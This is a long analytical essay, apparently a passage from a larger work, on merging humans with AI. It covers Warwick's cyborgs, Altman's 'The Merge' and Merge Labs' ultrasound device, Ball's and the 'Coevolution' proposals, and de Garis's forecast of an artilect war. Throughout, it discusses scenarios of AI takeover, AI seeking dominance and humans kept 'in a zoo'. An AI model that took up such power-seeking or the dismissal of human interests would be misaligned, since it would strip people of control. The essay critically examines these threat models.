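Warwick has good evidence that small changes to the brain can change a person. His father had severe agoraphobia, and surgeons treated it by drilling holes in his skull and cutting out some brain cells. Warwick says the operation cured his father completely. Stimulators implanted deep in the brain can also cause distinct emotional changes.

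This evidence, including Warwick's father losing a fear, shows that changing the brain can change what someone fears or feels, but not that adding a machine would make someone care less about biological humans.

Whether a machine part changes a person's values depends on what it does, not just on what it is made of. In Chalmers's thought experiment, artificial neurons do exactly what the old ones did, so the patient behaves as before, including in moral decisions. A chip that stored telephone numbers would probably not change its owner's values, but one that produced pleasure whenever the owner won an argument might change them a great deal.

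Levy shares Clark's view that people are already cyborgs, and puts the first ones about 100,000 years before Warwick. He traces the fear of adding technology to the mind back to Plato, who told of a king rejecting the gift of writing because it would ruin people's memories. He thinks implants don't threaten human nature any more than writing did.

Levy's argument works well against the 2002 trials, because a sonar cap is a new tool and people have always learned to use new tools. It works less well against a device that acts directly on the emotions. A reader can disagree with a book, but a stimulator could change what its user wanted without giving them anything to disagree with. Warwick describes the "intelligent" stimulators now in development as computers meant to "out-think the human brain" and stop it doing what it wants, in this case producing a tremor. He also expects cyborgs to have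 networked brains, and asks whether they would become "mere nodes". If a company or a machine controlled the network, the cyborg's values might come to resemble the controller's.

Gerdes, in *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, says that Warwick raises moral dilemmas without giving a framework for dealing with them. She suggests that people's shared understanding of what is good may depend on having similar bodies and vulnerabilities. This is a better reason to worry about cyborgs than their mixture of biological and artificial parts. Someone who no longer fell ill, aged or needed help might find it harder to understand people who did. But the cyborgs Warwick describes would still have human bodies and would have grown up as humans, with parents and friends who might not have upgraded.

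### Would more capable beings stop listening?

Warwick confuses ignoring people's opinions with ignoring their interests, and superior intelligence is a good reason only for ignoring their opinions. If cyborgs did turn out to be far more intelligent, they might have little use for an ordinary person's advice. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't ask the patient where to cut, but still needs the patient's consent and tries to keep the patient alive.

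Differences in ability between humans don't usually lead to the treatment Warwick predicts. Parents arrange their lives around the wishes of babies who can't speak, and adults look after relatives with dementia. Warwick could say that this care is loyalty to one's own kind and wouldn't extend to a different species, which is why he and Cerqui look at how people treat animals. They mention that people in the UK hunted foxes for sport "until recently". People stopped because Parliament banned hunting with dogs, largely for the sake of the foxes, who could offer nothing in return. Humans have mostly treated animals badly, but Warwick's argument doesn't account for exceptions like this one.

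A human in a room full of cyborgs would also have an advantage over the cow, because the cow can't explain what is wrong and the people around it have never been cows. The cyborgs would understand the human's objection, and many would remember when they might have made it themselves, though they could still reject it.

In *Upgrading Humans*, a reply to Warwick, the cultural historian Sawday (2008) objects to the picture of two kinds of intelligence fighting for supremacy. He calls it a "pseudo-Darwinian fantasy" because, like Levy, he thinks people have always been fused with their tools. His history is right, but it is less reassuring than he suggests. Peoples equally dependent on tools have conquered one another when some had better weapons. Cyborgs and biological humans could fight without being separate species or having different values if one group had a large enough advantage and wanted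 something the other had.

Greater ability makes it easier to ignore people, which is a real danger to anyone who declines to upgrade. But this doesn't show that cyborgs would choose to ignore them, let alone kill them, so Warwick's argument doesn't fully support his prediction. The philosopher Nicholas Agar also fears for unenhanced people, but his reason is that radically enhanced beings might have a higher moral status.

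### Why Warwick would upgrade anyway

Warwick expects humans to lose control whether or not anybody becomes a cyborg. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, he imagined intelligent machines ruling the world in 2050, because people were building networked systems they didn't understand and increasingly deferring to them. At best, humans would then live as pets or in a zoo. He told Futures Podcast that his remedy is "if you can't beat them join them". He welcomed Musk's plans for Neuralink as the same approach.

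Colton and his committee complained in 2000 that most AI researchers didn't share Warwick's predictions. That objection is weaker now, since many prominent researchers take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. But even if the danger from machines is real, that doesn't mean surgery is the right response.

Cerqui agrees with Warwick that *Homo sapiens* may disappear, and that societies now depend so heavily on technology that going back is hard to imagine. But Warwick thinks that people must merge with technology if they want a future, while Cerqui wants humans to preserve themselves as a species. She denies that evolution leaves people no choice, and argues that they decide what to build and then use evolution to justify the decision. She holds researchers responsible for the results, along with everyone who uses their devices, including herself, because she uses a computer and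 a mobile phone.

Warwick answers that individuals will want the upgrade and will get it. He compares implants to laser eye surgery, which once sounded crazy but became popular when people saw that it was safe and useful. This is a reasonable forecast if implants ever offer healthy people something they can't get from a phone. It also shows a problem with Cerqui's hope for a collective decision, since a few people or countries that refused to go along could make everyone else's restraint pointless. But if Warwick is right about both machines and cyborgs, upgrading some people would leave those who stay biological with two kinds of superior being to fear.

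Upgrading might not protect even the people who upgrade. Sawday quotes a question from *March of the Machines* about bargaining with machines that take over: "why should they listen when they are far more intelligent than we are?" Warwick later made the same argument about cyborgs and humans. If more intelligent beings have no reason to listen to less intelligent ones, a cyborg is safe only while it keeps up with the best machines, and its slow biological brain would make that difficult.

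## Sam Altman's proposal to merge, and Merge Labs

Warwick wants to join the machines because he expects them to win. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more hopeful, and argued in his short 2017 essay *The Merge* that people and machines could avoid a contest by merging. In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company he co-founded, announced that it would try to build a connection between people and machines.

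### One team

Altman predicts that unless people destroy themselves first, they will build superhuman AI, enhance their own genes and connect brains to machines, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. Humans would then share the world with something smarter. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, since only one can be. He would rather have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise he expects humans to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, as Musk also feared, and then to fade into a side branch of evolution.

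The argument depends heavily on what the two species want. Two parties who each want 100 units of energy can settle for 50 each, but they can't both be in charge. Altman doesn't explain why an AI system would want to be dominant. The usual answer is that a system might seek power because it helps with almost any goal. That is plausible for a system with long-term aims of its own, but much less so for one that does what somebody asks and then stops.

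Peace within Altman's team depends on its members caring about each other, and connecting an AI system to people's brains wouldn't obviously make it care about them. If it already cared, it could live peacefully with people while remaining separate. Altman could answer that a merger gives each part a reason to look after the other, as a person has a reason to look after both lungs. But that reason lasts only while each part needs the other. On Kurzweil's figures, the machine part would eventually do 99.9% of the thinking, and it might manage almost as well without the biological part.

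### From electrodes to friendship

Altman's idea of merging is very broad. He writes that people could put electrodes in their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He had already gone further in a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, quoted in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), where he described "the full-on-crazy version" as people uploading their brains to the cloud and added "I'd love that".

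This breadth makes the prediction almost certain to be right, but it weakens the recommendation. Many people already talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend, but friends are still separate and can come into conflict over something only one of them can have. Electrodes might bring a person and a machine closer together, but so far they mainly let paralysed people control computers. Uploading would remove the physical difference between the uploaded person and an AI system, but create one between that person and everyone who still had a body.

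Altman thinks the merge began before 2017. As evidence, he says that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. These examples don't fit the idea of a team well. He says that the algorithms pursue whatever their creators tell them to, and that he became "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist. In Aghion and Tirole's model this is a low α, because a feed that maximises the time people spend on it serves its owner better than its users. If using a feed counts as merging, then merging has already happened without making anybody's well-being the team's concern.

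A very close merger has the opposite problem, because a single mind has no teammates, even though it also has nobody to fight. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares Altman's single team to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. It also warns that advanced technology may tempt people to fuse into fewer beings. In Greg Egan's short story "Closer", for example, two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other, and finally become one digital entity. Altman's wording counts against the Borg comparison, because he describes a team whose members care about each other, which requires separate members. He doesn't say how close a merger can get before they stop being separate.

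### Would one team keep the peace?

Humans are already one species, and they fight constantly. Altman's best reply is that his argument only requires conflict within a species to be less disastrous than conflict between two. Most human wars end with many of the losers alive, partly because the winners want workers, taxpayers and trading partners, and partly because nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help. This reply is good if merged people have roughly equal abilities. If some had a thousand times the computing power of others, belonging to the same species would give the weaker ones little protection.

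People who don't merge would be outside the team. By Altman's reasoning, they and the merged beings would compete for dominance, so the merger would replace one conflict with another. A defender could say that the people outside might not want to be dominant, and that a powerful majority can leave a minority alone. The Amish reject much modern technology, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make them keep their children in school after the eighth grade. Their example shows that coexistence is possible, but they depend on the goodwill of a majority with the same kind of brain and on a constitution that protects religion, which merged beings might or might not keep.

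The machines may not want human partners either. Altman himself suggests that AI might consider the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing", and humans don't seek to merge with bonobos. His best answer is that people design the machines, so people could build AI that wanted human partners, or merge with it while it still depended on them.

But designers who could make a powerful AI system want human partners could presumably also make it want to keep people safe and free, without putting anything in anyone's brain. A merger would still give people a part in the decisions, which is worth a lot because people could be safe and still have no say in anything, like animals in a well-run zoo. That is a different benefit from preventing a conflict, which was the aim of Altman's argument. Whether people could merge with AI while it still needs them depends on how soon somebody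 can build a good enough connection.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* lists OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video-game executive Gabe Newell among the investors. OpenAI invested the most, in a round that valued Merge Labs at $850 million, according to a TechCrunch summary in Simplify's *Merge Labs*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that the company will also work with Merge Labs on AI models for science, and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity".

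Two of the other founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, know Altman through World, a project to verify people's identities. The scientists are Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound devices for imaging the brain. Core Memory's reporter put Altman in touch with Norman in 2024. Blania says he became convinced that a brain device is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). He wants it to make people more imaginative and better at understanding things, which is closer to Musk's hope of keeping up with AI than to Altman's hope of avoiding a conflict with it.

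Merge wants to use ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, instead of electrodes like Neuralink's. When neurons are active, more blood flows to them. A device sends in sound waves, which scatter off red blood cells, and repeatedly records the echoes. Software then picks out the parts of the image that change quickly, which show where blood is moving. Norman puts the resolution at about a tenth of a millimetre. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains very roughly 30,000 neurons, so a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide would hold about 30, and the device would measure the blood flow to all of them together.

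*Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the equipment can take a picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but that the blood's slow response limits the useful timing to one or two seconds. If the device gets one clear reading every 1.5 seconds, each reading would have to carry 15 bits to match the 10 bits per second of an expert typist. That means distinguishing 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, different intentions. Seeing more of the brain would help, but this is a very demanding target for a company that promises much higher bandwidth. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which reports on an article in Nature, concludes that the method can't read a patient's intentions in real time.

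Merge hopes to put specially designed proteins into neurons so that ultrasound can detect the cells' activity directly, without relying on signals from blood. The company won't say how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the most likely method, but Core Memory points out that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Healthy customers would also have to accept a genetic change to their brains, so the method is less gentle than a comparison with pregnancy scans suggests.

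The skull is another obstacle, because ultrasound doesn't pass through it easily. *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) notes that researchers have imaged human brain activity with ultrasound during surgery, and in a patient whose skull had been repaired with a material that lets sound through. Merge's first device might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, which would require an operation. There are signs that engineers can avoid the need for surgery. In June 2026 another company published a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull (Aleph, *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, 2026). The method used tiny bubbles in the blood to show where the vessels are, which is much easier than showing what someone is thinking.

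Ultrasound could also send signals into the brain. Focusing several beams on one point changes how the neurons there fire, and genetic engineering can make chosen cells more sensitive to the sound. According to Zhang, systems that both read and stimulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and scientists don't yet know whether years of exposure would be safe.

Merge's public record since its launch is thin. In May 2026 an industry tracker, BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, listed the device as pre-clinical, with no published data from humans. Built In Vancouver's *Merge Labs* lists a staff of 32 and advertises jobs growing neurons in the laboratory and studying how the immune system reacts to proteins, which are sensible roles to fill at the very beginning of such a project. In October, Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) still described Merge as building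 its interface, while a rival, Bridge Neurotech, was already recruiting healthy volunteers for an ultrasound study. Bridge's founder, Will Biederman, also co-founded Forest Neurotech and designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants. Shapiro's university laboratory has continued to produce results. Caltech's *Illuminating Brain Tumors Using Acoustic Tools* (2026) describes two new ways of tracking brain tumours with ultrasound, but these are medical research and don't demonstrate Merge's product.

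Blania expects the work to take "many years", and Il Sole 24 Ore says decades. Altman's plan therefore has the same problem as Kurzweil's forecast, because AI is likely to arrive long before the connection does. OpenAI is counting on AI to speed up the research.

Even with a finished device, the user might not approve each instruction. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July to join the start-up Conduit, imagines an appealing version of this in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). A researcher in 2027 wears a band around her head and glances at some charts. The system notices that the labels confuse her and, without asking, sends an AI agent an instruction based on her confusion. Later she thinks about a lunch appointment while making coffee, and the agent decides to update a chart for it, which she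 never asked it to do. She is delighted, and perhaps most users would be.

### Tools and descendants

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Merge Labs fits this description well, since a device for directing AI augments the person who uses it.

The statement fits less well with the 2017 essay. A tool does not want to be the dominant species, so if OpenAI's systems remain tools, the conflict Altman described will never start and nobody needs to merge to prevent it. If they could become rivals, calling them "tools" is a hope about how the work will turn out. The essay also calls humans the first species "to design our own descendants", and descendants usually replace their ancestors.

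The two positions are compatible, since the essay predicts what somebody will eventually build and the statement describes what one company is trying to build, perhaps because it fears the alternative. Torres is less charitable and thinks Altman was trying to calm people frightened by AI layoffs. Whatever the motive, if superhuman AI is coming, as Altman wrote in 2017, one company's choice to make tools wouldn't prevent it.

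### Who would be allowed to merge

In The Nation in July 2026, Torres asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and who would be allowed onto them. Torres doesn't believe everyone would be allowed. Technology billionaires already live in gated communities, build bunkers and dream of moving to Mars, so Torres expects them to treat the digital world as another escape from the masses.

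The prediction about billionaires' motives is the weaker part of this. Rich people may like living apart, but technology companies have mostly grown rich by selling to the mass market, and Shapiro says Merge wants its device to reach "as many people as possible." The first handheld mobile phone cost almost $4,000 in 1983, and within a few decades most adults had a mobile phone. Merging might become cheap in the same way. But a few decades could be too long, because if the device made people much more capable, its early users could write the rules for everyone else, a power that early mobile phones didn't give their owners.

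The question about ownership is harder to answer, because an uploaded person would depend entirely on whoever ran the computer and couldn't leave the way a tenant can leave a bad landlord. The operator could slow them down, copy them, charge them more or switch them off. Unless the law treated uploaded people as people, they might have fewer rights than biological humans.

Torres also argues that uploading would replace humanity. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and wouldn't age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them would blur, and they might become one hive mind. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, which could be called "digital posthumans".

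Whether uploads would count as a species depends partly on the definition, because biologists usually separate species by breeding, and software doesn't breed. Chalmers's question of whether an upload is the same person as the original matters more to anyone considering uploading.

But Torres's conclusion seriously weakens Altman's argument. If uploaded minds are a different species from biological humans, and two species that want dominance come into conflict, then uploading would produce the rivalry that merging was meant to prevent. Altman can reply that he recommends a milder merger. Merge's planned device would leave its users with their bodies and brains, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. Torres reports, however, that Altman himself has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

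### Dean Ball's case for fusion

In early 2024, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, made a case for merging with AI that doesn't depend on a war between species. He doubts that the main problem is AI wanting to harm people. He is more worried that people will lose control of a world that has become too complicated for them.

Like Clark and Levy, Ball thinks that writing changed what a mind could do, and he expects AI to do it again. He predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten, then 100, then 1,000, and that what a person can achieve will depend less on skill and more on choosing good goals. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably "the only way we'll be able to keep up" with everything these systems produce. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that read electrical signals from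 the scalp, though he says a better user interface might be enough.

The company comparison shows how hard keeping up would be. If 1,000 AI employees each wrote one page a day, and the owner took two minutes to read a page, reading everything would take 33 hours a day. Human chief executives solve this by delegating, which gives their subordinates practical authority. Ball hopes that fusion would let people think and communicate in larger units of meaning, so that a whole web of ideas could pass between person and machine at once. This would answer much of the objection about slow brains. But he offers it as speculation, and admits that nobody knows whether any of these technologies will let humans keep pace.

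He has a better point about tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but can't easily write down. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. AI trained on text will miss some of this knowledge, and a closer link to people could supply it. That would give a machine a reason to want human partners, something Altman's argument doesn't provide. But the reason might not last, because a system that had learned what the nurse knows could use that knowledge without the nurse.

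Ball treats merging as a personal decision that governments should mostly leave alone. He wants strong protection for data about what goes on in people's minds, and asks what a subpoena or a search warrant should be able to obtain once such data exists. He also wants people to be able to refuse to merge, and worries most about this. He thinks those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and doubts that markets would protect the rest. Torres has the opposite fear, that most people won't be able to merge. Some investors seem to expect the pressure that Ball describes. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that many in Silicon Valley foresee people being willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

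So Ball needs the government he distrusts. His position is consistent, since one can oppose regulating a technology while wanting the law to protect people who refuse it. But that protection would have to come from a state in which merged people probably held most of the important jobs. Those laws would be much easier to write early, when nearly all the voters are still biological, yet Ball advises governments to use the early stage to gather knowledge before making rules.

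### Coevolution

On 4 December 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "vie" announced their resignation to work full-time on "Coevolution". *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the posts. vie suspects that people are heading for permanent disempowerment, and had begun to feel the job at OpenAI was no longer helping. Researchers often use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI destroys humanity. vie thinks "p(zoo)" is the better number to worry about, because they see kind machines ruling over humans as the most likely outcome.

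Companies are preparing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and vie considers their voluntary slowdowns insufficient. In vie's view, people should pace the development of the most advanced models and first make themselves smarter with brain technology, with AI's help, "so we can make a more educated decision". If people are going to build a superintelligence, vie writes, they should become superintelligent as well.

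Becoming wise enough to decide whether to build a superintelligence is a much more modest aim than keeping level with one. Keeping level would run into all the difficulties of a slow biological brain, while deciding wisely might take only a moderate improvement, and vie is surely right that human intelligence is unlikely to have reached its ceiling. However, no brain device has yet made a healthy person smarter. It is also unclear that a lack of intelligence is the obstacle to deciding well. The people running AI companies are already very clever, and competition gives them reasons to hurry that a higher IQ wouldn't remove.

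Coevolution addresses Altman's timing problem more fully than his own essay, in which his only answer was worldwide coordination. But it requires somebody to hold AI back until the neuroscience catches up. If Blania's "many years" means ten, AI developers everywhere would have to restrain themselves for about that long. Ball argued that firm limits would require governments to police software across the world, or to control or destroy data centres. He may be exaggerating, since a slowdown could begin with the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, but it would have to include companies in rival countries.

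Huffman, a software engineer, is sceptical for another reason. He has sometimes thought that a mathematical coprocessor connected to his brain would be handy, but he would refuse an internet connection, which he thinks is closer to vie's plan. The distinction is useful because a coprocessor would only do the calculations its owner requested, whereas an internet connection would bring the risk of outside interference that Warwick described. Huffman can't see what guardrails would stop coevolution from leading to the doom or the zoo it is meant to avoid.

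## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over building superior minds

Altman hopes merging would put people and machines on the same side. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, thinks merged people would bring a war closer. In his conference paper *The Artilect War*, he forecasts that a conflict over whether to build superhuman machines will kill billions of people late this century. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence.

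De Garis sympathized with both sides. When he wrote the paper, he was about to start a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 small neural networks. In *The Artilect War* (2001), an early draft of his book on the subject, he says the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe, and that he is terrified of what might happen if the work succeeds too well.

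### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The people de Garis calls Cosmists want to build artilects. They think human concerns look petty in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and they see humanity as a step toward a higher form of being. He expects them to have powerful allies, because artificial brains would become the world's largest industry and neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead.

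Terrans oppose building artilects because the machines might decide that humans are a pest. De Garis compares this to a person swatting a mosquito without considering that no engineer could build one. He accepts that artilects might respect the species that made them. Terrans answer that nobody could be sure of this, especially if engineers produced the machines by a kind of artificial evolution and couldn't predict their behavior. Terrans would also accuse the Cosmists of risking other people's lives.

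Cyborgs, in de Garis's sense, are people who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains bit by bit. Some of them share Altman's hope that merging with machines would prevent a conflict. If every human became an artilect, there would be no ordinary humans left to threaten and nothing to fight about.

De Garis thinks the Terrans would reject this. They would see an advanced cyborg as much the same as an artilect, since the added hardware would do nearly all of its thinking. They would also be horrified to see their own children become something alien. So they would count the Cyborgs as Cosmists, and the more cyborgs they met in daily life, the sooner they would attack.

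If he is right, even a plan for everybody to merge would be dangerous during the transition. Once half the population had merged, the other half would be living among beings it feared. The unmerged half would grow weaker with each merger but would still be strong enough to fight.

De Garis probably underestimates how carefully the Terrans would distinguish between cyborgs. They could accept a paralysed man with a Neuralink implant and object only to additions above a certain power, just as governments let people own hunting rifles but not missiles. Many Terrans would also have cyborgs in the family, and a parent horrified by what a daughter has done to her brain doesn't usually want her dead.

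### The arithmetic of godlike machines

The resemblance between cyborgs and artilects depends on how much computing power engineers could pack into a small piece of matter. De Garis starts with the brain, which he says has about 10^11 neurons. Each connects to about 10^4 others, and each connection carries at most 10 bits per second, for a total of

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bit operations per second.

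De Garis bases his estimate of the machine's capacity on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He calculated that if the doubling lasted until about 2020, engineers could store one bit on a single atom. By his count, an object the size of an apple has a trillion trillion (10^24) atoms. If each one could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object would perform 10^39 operations per second. He gives roughly 10^40, which is fair because a real apple has about ten times as many atoms as he assumed. His figure for a machine the size of an asteroid is a trillion times higher.

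| Machine | Bit operations per second | Compared with the brain | Extra yes-or-no choices it could search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^16 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10^40 | 10^24 | 80 |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10^52 | 10^36 | 120 |

Judging by the ratios, the brain is far below the limit of what matter can compute. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, so a hand-held machine performing 10^40 would not break any known law of physics.

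It would be extremely hard to build, though. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. If the machine erased 10^40 bits every second, it would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that an ordinary computer this powerful would explode. He was counting on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so can in principle avoid the heat, but nobody has made it work anywhere near this scale.

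The ratios don't show that an artilect would be a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a person, as the last column of the table illustrates. If a machine solves puzzles by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. Since 10^24 is about 2^80, the hand-held machine could handle only 80 more choices than a machine as fast as the brain could in the same time. In chess, where a player often has about 35 legal moves, it could look about 15 turns further ahead. A cleverer method that ignored hopeless moves might gain as much on a much slower computer. The brain also gives us reason not to equate operations with thought, since it performs 10^16 operations per second by de Garis's count but produces only about ten bits per second of behaviour by Zheng and Meister's.

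In the 2001 draft, de Garis says colleagues had accused him of assuming capacity was enough. He replies that nature builds intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules, so it can be done, and that molecule-sized robots will eventually show scientists how the brain does it. Like Kurzweil, he wrongly expected AI to depend on advances in neuroscience.

His forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 was wrong for anything people could buy. In 2017 IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom, at a temperature close to absolute zero. The largest solid-state drive on sale in 2020 fit in one hand and held 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits. That is about a billionth of de Garis's trillion trillion bits. Closing the gap would take 30 more doublings, which at one every two years would finish around 2080. That would still be in time for a war late this century, but chipmakers have found each doubling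 harder than the last. De Garis has meanwhile moved on to "femtotech", engineering on a scale far below that of the atom, which he discusses in an interview summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation.

The missed date barely weakens the forecast of a conflict between Cosmists and Terrans, because machines don't have to be godlike to frighten people, and AI is already making major discoveries on ordinary chips. The date matters more for the part of the forecast about Cyborgs. On de Garis's figures, a speck of hardware a millionth the size of the hand-held machine would perform 10^34 operations per second, a billion billion times as many as the brain it was attached to. A Terran would understandably regard its owner as a machine. No such speck exists, so for now Terrans have much more reason to quarrel with AI companies than with people who have implants.

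### From household robots to a first strike

De Garis expects the conflict to start with household robots, which engineers build using discoveries about the brain and owners replace every few years with smarter models. Eventually the owners notice that the robots are catching up with them in intelligence. A debate that only technical people had followed spreads to the public, and political parties form around the three camps. Then somebody assassinates the head of a company that builds artificial brains, and others set fire to robot factories.

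The Terrans must now act before artilects and advanced cyborgs exist, because no human army could defeat such beings. The Terrans seize control of the world government that de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists, who have been reading the Terrans' arguments for years and have their own weapons, strike back, and billions die.

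The first few steps are believable, although chatbots started the public debate and robots had little to do with it. The death threat that Alpöge reported after the Riemann proof expresses the sort of anger de Garis had in mind, but threats against individuals are common and rarely lead to wars.

The world government is harder to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. De Garis thinks nobody will be able to stop the development of artilects, largely because the United States and China are military rivals. A government strong enough to rule them both would have ended that rivalry, and it could ban artilects without killing anybody. Without such a government, the Terrans would have no single government to seize and would have to win power separately in every country able to build the machines.

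His estimate of the deaths comes from a graph of major wars, on which the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million. Growth at the same rate would give about 9 billion deaths by 2090, but that is close to everyone alive, which is a good reason to doubt that the curve will continue. The graph also leaves out cases that don't fit the trend. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed around 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. Those weapons could kill billions of people, but a trend drawn through three wars is no evidence that anyone will use them that way.

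### Would a first strike make sense?

War harms both sides, so rivals who agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one reason they sometimes fail is that a side losing power may attack because its rival can't credibly promise to be generous later. Fearon writes about states, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, so it can also apply to camps that live in the same countries.

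Suppose the Terrans face an alliance of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The two sides will divide something worth 1, such as control over which minds people may build, once, after power has shifted. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The Terrans would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.1 after the shift.

If the Terrans fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If they wait, the alliance can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. That leaves the Terrans with at most 0.2, so they do better to attack now.

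The attack gives the alliance an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the two sides get a total of 0.8 when they could have shared 1. Both would prefer a deal that gave the Terrans 0.7 and the alliance 0.3. The alliance would promise this today, but the Terrans know that after the shift it could insist on at least 0.8. If a court or a treaty could enforce such a promise, any share for the Terrans between 0.6 and 0.8 would leave both sides better off than a war.

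A smaller shift would also make peace possible. If the Terrans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5 before the division, the alliance could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a later war. A settlement could then give the Terrans 0.6, as much as they would get by attacking now. In this example, peace becomes impossible when the Terrans' chance of winning falls by more than 0.2, the combined damage that war would do to the two sides.

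Even a large shift need not lead to war if it is slow and the sides have something to divide at every stage. In Fearon's full model they make a new division each round. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the alliance's chances of winning a war in this round and the next, *c* the cost of war to the Terrans, and δ how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now. The Terrans attack if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

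If δ is 0.9 and the alliance's chance jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 in one round, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.001, so the Terrans attack. Even if the alliance conceded everything at stake in the current round, that wouldn't make up for what the Terrans would lose in later rounds. But if the alliance's chance rises by only 10 percent each round, from 0.3 to 0.33 and so on, the left side stays below zero. The alliance can then keep the peace by making a concession in every round, and its chance passes 0.9 after about twelve rounds without a war. Powell likewise concludes that the dangerous shifts are both large and rapid.

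AI could well produce a shift of that kind, and promises about it would be unusually hard to keep, because the Cosmists would be promising on behalf of machines that, according to de Garis, nobody can predict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to countries. It argues that the first country to build a superintelligence would probably become too strong for anyone to punish, which would make its earlier treaties worthless. The post suggests developing better lie detectors for leaders, and AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Such an AI would come closest to solving the Terrans' problem, because the machine itself would keep the promise, but the Terrans would need a way to check that it would refuse.

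In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the terms of a later peace, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. De Garis's Terrans fear extermination, which gives them a stronger motive to strike early. It also means the alliance couldn't buy them off with a bigger share of the profits from AI, because they would need a guarantee of survival.

Two other parts of de Garis's forecast make a first strike less attractive. He expects the defence ministries to side with the Cosmists, which would greatly reduce the Terrans' chance of winning. If that chance were 0.3 today instead of 0.7, fighting would be worth 0.2 to them, no more than they might get by waiting. A war that kills billions would also do each side far more harm than 0.1. If the harm were 0.4, the Terrans, with a 0.7 chance of winning, could expect 0.3 from fighting now and as much as 0.5 from a later settlement.

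The Terrans might still attack if they expected a quick purge. De Garis imagines them deciding to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. This would be mass murder, which would be enough to stop most people. Judged only by the number of lives saved, in a world of 8 billion, a purge that killed 5 million people and removed all danger from artilects would save lives on average if the risk of extinction was above about 1 in 1,600. If the purge turned into a war that killed 3 billion, the risk would have to be above 37.5%.

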